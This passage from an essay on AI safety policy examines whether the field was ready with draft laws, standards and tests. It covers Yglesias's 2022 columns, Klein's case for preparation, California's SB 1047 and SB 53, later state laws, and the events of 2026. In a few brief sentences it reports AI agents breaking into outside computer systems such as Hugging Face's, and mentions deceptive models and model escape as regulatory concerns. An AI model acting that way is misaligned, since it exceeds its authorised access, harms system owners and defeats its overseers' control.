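The clearest public warning came from a journalist, nine weeks before ChatGPT's release. In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, Matthew Yglesias (2022) wrote that as a policy columnist he wanted someone to tell him what the government should do, but that the frustrating answer on AI risk had long been to "worry more". He had just spent several days talking to people at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which overlapped heavily with the safety field. He wrote that nobody there was "locked and loaded with an incredibly compelling regulatory plan".

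He did hear some suggestions. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so governments could let it sell only to chipmakers that accept certain rules. Those rules might require a remote off switch or limit how many chips a customer can link together. He admitted that this showed where to regulate but did not settle what the rules should be. The Commerce Department announced its chip controls on China nine days later.

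In another column that year, Yglesias wrote that he had told people working on AI risk he would like to write about policy if they had ideas for him, "but they mostly don't". He was publishing five columns a week and had many readers in Washington, so this was an offer of free publicity.

Others noticed the problem too, in a 2022 online argument about whether governments could ban dangerous AI research. One person complained that officials kept asking what to do while "all the experts shrug or disagree with each other". A sceptic wanted to see a ban written in enough detail to be a law, and asked how an approval office would find staff who could recognise dangerous code.

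Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also predicted the change in public interest. In 2022 he thought AI systems would soon do well enough on the MMLU exam for Google to see them as a threat to its search engine. He had also heard well-connected guests at a rich person's party worrying about AI. He cut back on technical research and worked on outreach and introductory documents. He also delayed one finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4. Although his forecast was good, he prepared explanations of the risk rather than draft laws.

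One participant in the 2023 discussion warned against judging the field in hindsight, since it could have prepared for many futures that never came. That is a reasonable excuse for not predicting ChatGPT or a Senate hearing in May 2023, but a weaker one for the proposals' lack of detail, which people were already pointing out in 2022. There was still time then to start drafting a bill, though not to train a China specialist or finish a technical standard.

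The lack of an antitrust safe harbour is even harder to excuse. In his September 2022 column, Yglesias suggested that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department publicly promise not to prosecute companies for good-faith cooperation on safety. As far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had drafted a letter making that promise by 2025. Drafting it would have taken little time or money, and ChatGPT had been out for more than two years, so surprise was no longer an excuse. Probably nobody was responsible for writing it, and it would have done little for anyone's reputation. Some people may also have thought the letter wasn't worth writing, since Yglesias himself doubted that antitrust law was what stopped companies from cooperating.

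### What could planning have supplied?

One way to separate a failure of planning from a lack of knowledge is to look at how long each job took once somebody tried it. Counting back from the Senate hearing of May 2023 gives a rough latest starting date:

| What was missing | Time it took, or would take | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Full licensing bill | About 9 months | August 2022 |
| First European standard for the AI Act | 38 months | March 2020 |
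| Adviser experienced in national security or China | Several years | Before 2020, at a guess |
| Interpretability audit with known error rates on a frontier model | Nobody had done it by late 2026 | Unknown |

Not having the bill ready was clearly a planning failure, while preparing the standard would have taken unusual foresight. Capability tests fall in between. Researchers could have practised on weaker models, agreed on how to report results and negotiated access with the companies, but they couldn't have finished tests for abilities that no model had yet.

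Interpretability is the clearest case of a problem that better planning could not have solved. After 2023, companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind had money, skilled staff and full access to their own models, and they still didn't produce a method that a regulator could rely on. A few more researchers in 2018 would probably not have done better, especially since the models that auditors wanted to understand did not exist yet. They might have made some discoveries sooner, but no one could have ensured that those discoveries came by the time governments needed them.

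In June 2024, Reuel and colleagues called for targeted research to make current regulatory proposals work, and for closer collaboration between technical researchers and policymakers. However long the research took, the collaboration could have started well before GPT-4. They also warned that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules might fail to make products safe while burdening research and favouring the largest companies. A bill drafted in 2022 without technical advice could have had those faults. With that advice, its drafters could at least have told Schumer's staff which explanations of a chatbot's answers were not yet possible, and left them out of the bill.

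## Would better preparation have changed what governments did?

Senators might have ignored a licensing bill even if one had been ready for Sam Altman's hearing. The best evidence on whether better preparation would have mattered comes from later cases in which legislators had full texts to work with, first in California and then in Washington.

### Klein's case for preparation

The journalist Ezra Klein argued for preparation in July 2023, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI*. He expected Congress to legislate only after something went wrong in a fairly ordinary way, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous online scam. His interviewer suggested having ambitious ideas ready but keeping them private until then, and Klein replied that they should be available for other people to use.

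He thought officials in a hurry use whatever ideas are available from sources they already know and trust. Advocates therefore had to work out their ideas in detail, expose those ideas to criticism, and get to know the decision-makers. A think-tank report with seven readers can matter, he said, if five of them are congressional staff who have to work on the issue. He gave the example of *Jump-Starting America*, a book by two economists that he understood had influenced the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidising American chip factories.

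By this standard, much of the field's early work was not readily available to policymakers. For example, most congressional aides could not access Abi Olvera's database of policy ideas.

What happened in 2023 fits Klein's argument fairly well. Governments adopted measures that specialists could supply quickly, including a compute threshold for reporting and an international scientific report. But these were also the politically easy options, since none of them stopped a company from releasing a model. So it's impossible to tell from 2023 alone whether governments chose these measures because the measures were ready or because hardly anyone objected to them.

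### Reasons to doubt it

If politics decided the outcome, a better draft would only have given opponents something more specific to attack. Leicht thinks advocates attempted more than the policy window allowed. A safety rule creates paperwork at once, but its main benefit is preventing a future disaster, so few voters notice any improvement. The companies that must comply notice the costs immediately and can pay lobbyists to oppose the rule. The Center for AI Policy's bill was complete but still had no sponsor.

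Others deny that the field was unprepared. Participants in the 2023 online discussion pointed to the famous scientists who had signed the extinction statement, the sympathetic press coverage and the British government's money for safety research. Soon after Biden's executive order, one writer argued that governments would regulate AI seriously without much more pushing, and gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that American rules would include sensible checks for deceptive models by 2035. Sceptics replied that the trend might reverse, and it did, at least for a while. Trump revoked the order, and Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* quotes Vice President JD Vance saying at the Paris summit in early 2025, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". The field did well at winning attention and helping to build institutions, but had much less success with binding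 rules.

A third objection is that readiness could have done harm, because a well-prepared field would have put its 2023 ideas into law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They argue that governments find it hard to change a system of regulation once they have committed to it. Leicht adds that advocates who had stressed AI-made pathogens lost credibility when early studies found limited risks.

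### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a good test of these views, because it had a full text and a legislator willing to promote it. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4 came out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors. In California, a co-sponsor is an organisation that promotes a bill and often helps write it.

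Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile article, claims that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name". It also quotes a centre employee who said the centre set up the Action Fund after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. If that is right, a legislator sought help and found people who could provide the text of a bill, much as Klein recommended.

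The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have acted if those models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to know who their customers were. The bill was milder than the Center for AI Policy's bill because it didn't require a licence.

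Wiener weakened the bill further in August. He dropped a proposed regulatory agency but kept a smaller board, and he lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Fortune (2024) reported that the amendments took account of many of the industry's concerns, but Leicht found that the bill's most vocal critics hardly softened. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations had campaigned against the bill, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models. OpenAI also argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government.

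OpenAI could oppose a state law without contradicting Altman's 2023 request for federal licences, but its earlier enthusiasm was a poor guide to how it would react to an actual bill.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. According to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* (2024), he also objected that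 the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

Better drafting could not have satisfied everyone. Winter and Bullock report that earlier versions of SB 1047 did not have the $100 million threshold, and think it was probably added to reassure start-ups. Removing it would have partly answered Newsom but alarmed the start-ups again. Meeting his complaint about high-risk settings would have required a different kind of law. A veto message is a politician's public explanation, so we can't tell from it how much the lobbying mattered. In a statement thanking Newsom, CalChamber said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

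Winter and Bullock use the same cost threshold to show how badly early rules can become outdated. Within four months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The base model also used only about a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold, so SB 1047 would not have covered it even without the cost threshold. The bill would have missed an important model while still applying to any that crossed both thresholds. That is a weakness, but it isn't evidence that the bill would have done harm.

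### What the later laws kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI, which came out in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener used its recommendations in a second bill, SB 53, which his office said turned companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored this bill too, and its director stressed in a press release from Encode that the protections came from Newsom's own commission. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

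New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026. The comparison below draws on CSIS's analysis.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |
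| Outside audits | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

The three later laws shorten the time limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

SB 1047 therefore proved useful later. Wiener reused its safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and proposal for a public computing cluster. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who had supported the bill, soon afterwards brought that experience to the EU's Code of Practice as chair of one of its working groups. CSIS found that the same companies, academics and campaign groups had helped shape most of these rules, and that state legislators had coordinated with each other.

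SB 53's success also fits Klein's point about trust, since Newsom had chosen the experts himself. But Wiener had dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing providers, so Newsom may have found the bill easier to sign because it was weaker. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

Audit requirements help separate the two explanations. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, as did California's SB 53 for part of the summer of 2025, but legislators in both states removed the requirement. Illinois kept it. All three states had wording for an audit requirement, so a lack of text can't explain why only Illinois adopted one. CSIS describes fierce industry opposition to the audits in New York.

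If audits are compulsory, someone must also decide who counts as an auditor, a question Luke Muehlhauser had left open in 2023. Two California bills from 2025 addressed this. In its original form, AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety work, and gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection gives companies a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

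### The second surge of attention

The White House became more interested in safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the government was studying an order under which such models could be released only after being "proven safe", but nobody had tests that could prove this. The order that followed in June only let companies volunteer to give the government early access. CSIS doesn't say whether the lack of tests contributed to the weaker order.

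Attention grew again that summer after AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation.

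At the end of September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. Biden's officials had presented the 2023 voluntary commitments as a step towards government action, whereas Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

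Congress had far more to choose from than in 2023. In the autumn, Anthropic gave members a complete draft bill that reused language from California's recent AI laws. Under the bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review the largest developers regularly, and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

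This draft settles most of the questions senators could not get answered in May 2023, including who would enforce the law and how. But it comes from a company the law would regulate, and it would override some state laws, so it may not meet Klein's condition that officials trust the source.

Other people, including the company employees who had signed the letter on pacing, wanted ways to slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In December a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give slow-moving legislators time to write good laws. If he is right, a lack of preparation is a reason to pause.

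The shutdown requirement came back too. CSIS had found in June that this part of SB 1047 had lost support, and that none of the later state bills it studied in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included a shutdown requirement. By the end of the year, some members of Congress wanted companies to keep a "kill switch", and the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* listed an AI Kill Switch Act among the proposals with bipartisan appeal. The idea had been available since 2024, but members of Congress returned to it only because of the events of 2026. Klein expected prepared ideas to work in roughly this way, although nobody has shown that the new bill borrows SB 1047's wording.

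Voters increased the pressure in November. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives. Democrats also disagree about licensing and liability.

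### Political will, research or capacity?

The head of a think tank that briefs European officials argued in mid-2026 that the main thing lacking was now political will. They said many useful measures were ready, but few decision-makers had ever seriously discussed losing control of AI. By the think tank head's count, 40 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence. The think tank head also admitted that their group had been too slow to make use of the interest in Mythos, which suggests that preparation still mattered.

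Some policies still depend on research. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because their behavior is harder to understand. The two sides are partly talking about different policies. Congress could require incident reports now if it had the votes, but a slowdown that rival countries trust would also need better ways to check what each country is doing.

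Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They would start with reporting duties, whistleblower protection and public testing bodies, then add audits. They would let an agency define "frontier model" so that it could update the definition without a new law. They also suggest rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. Whittlestone likewise wants people to draft blueprints for regulation that has no chance of passing today but might pass after an AI incident.

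Some of this capacity could take little effort to build. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each send the department one email every few months. None of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. But the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it, which shows that capacity that depends on an executive order can disappear with a change of president.

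The American AI Safety Institute has done better. It survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by mid-2026 it had agreements with five leading companies to test their models before release. So when Mythos appeared, the government had staff who could examine such a model, as Leicht had hoped. But they had no power to stop its release, which a government would need if a test found a serious danger. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger rules may become necessary but give no date by which governments should stop preparing and act.

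### Which gaps changed the outcome?

A lack of **technical standards** held governments back in one case, when the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. The AI safety field was only partly responsible for those standards, which mostly concern uses such as hiring. The lack of standards for frontier models weakened the EU's rules on them but didn't stop the EU from adopting rules. Standards are still scarce. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable standards, but NIST would have to write them first.

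The shortage of tests also weakened what governments adopted. The state laws, for example, rely heavily on plans that developers write themselves. A licensing law would have been weakened more, because to refuse a licence, a regulator needs a test it can defend. The shortage continues, though Anthropic's draft would require the government to show a judge that a specific disaster was foreseeable.

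Legislators can partly avoid the problem by making developers liable for harm. A court would decide afterwards whether a developer had tested its model reasonably, so Congress would not have to choose the tests in advance. Klein compared this approach with the law on microwave ovens, whose makers pay if one explodes but not if somebody uses one to hit another person. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a federal liability law for AI. But compensation is little use after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer.

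**Interpretability** made no visible difference, because no government made approval of a model depend on it. Klein saw its immaturity as an opportunity. He thought Congress could win a political fight to require a level of interpretability that no major system could meet, which would slow the companies down until they improved. Schumer kept explainability in his framework even after people told him it might be impossible, but Congress never made it law, so Klein's plan was never tested. The research is still not ready for regulators to rely on.

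The shortage of people who understood national security and China probably weakened the case for regulation, though it is hard to say by how much. By June 2023, specialists had published replies to the argument that regulation would mean losing to China, but many officials continued to believe it. More advisers would have helped with details, such as which rules would delay American companies the least. Congress still lacks this expertise. In November 2026, more than two dozen House members formed a caucus on AI safety that will try to work out the causes of AI incidents with help from its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.

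Not having designs for an international agency or a compute cap made no visible difference either, because the leading governments didn't want to give up that much control. If they had been willing, the lack of reliable inspection methods would have been the obstacle, as it still would be today.

The lack of **draft law** probably didn't change what Congress did. Congress failed to pass the complete bills it received later, and by late 2026 it had plenty of text to work from, but its members still did not agree enough to pass a bill. The best counterargument is that a finished bill might have attracted sponsors during a few months in 2023. In May of that year, Altman and several senators favoured licences, and the industry had not yet organised against regulation as it later did over SB 1047. The bill would still have had to get through a divided Congress, and companies might have turned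 against it once they read the details. It had little chance of passing, but preparing it would have taken few resources.
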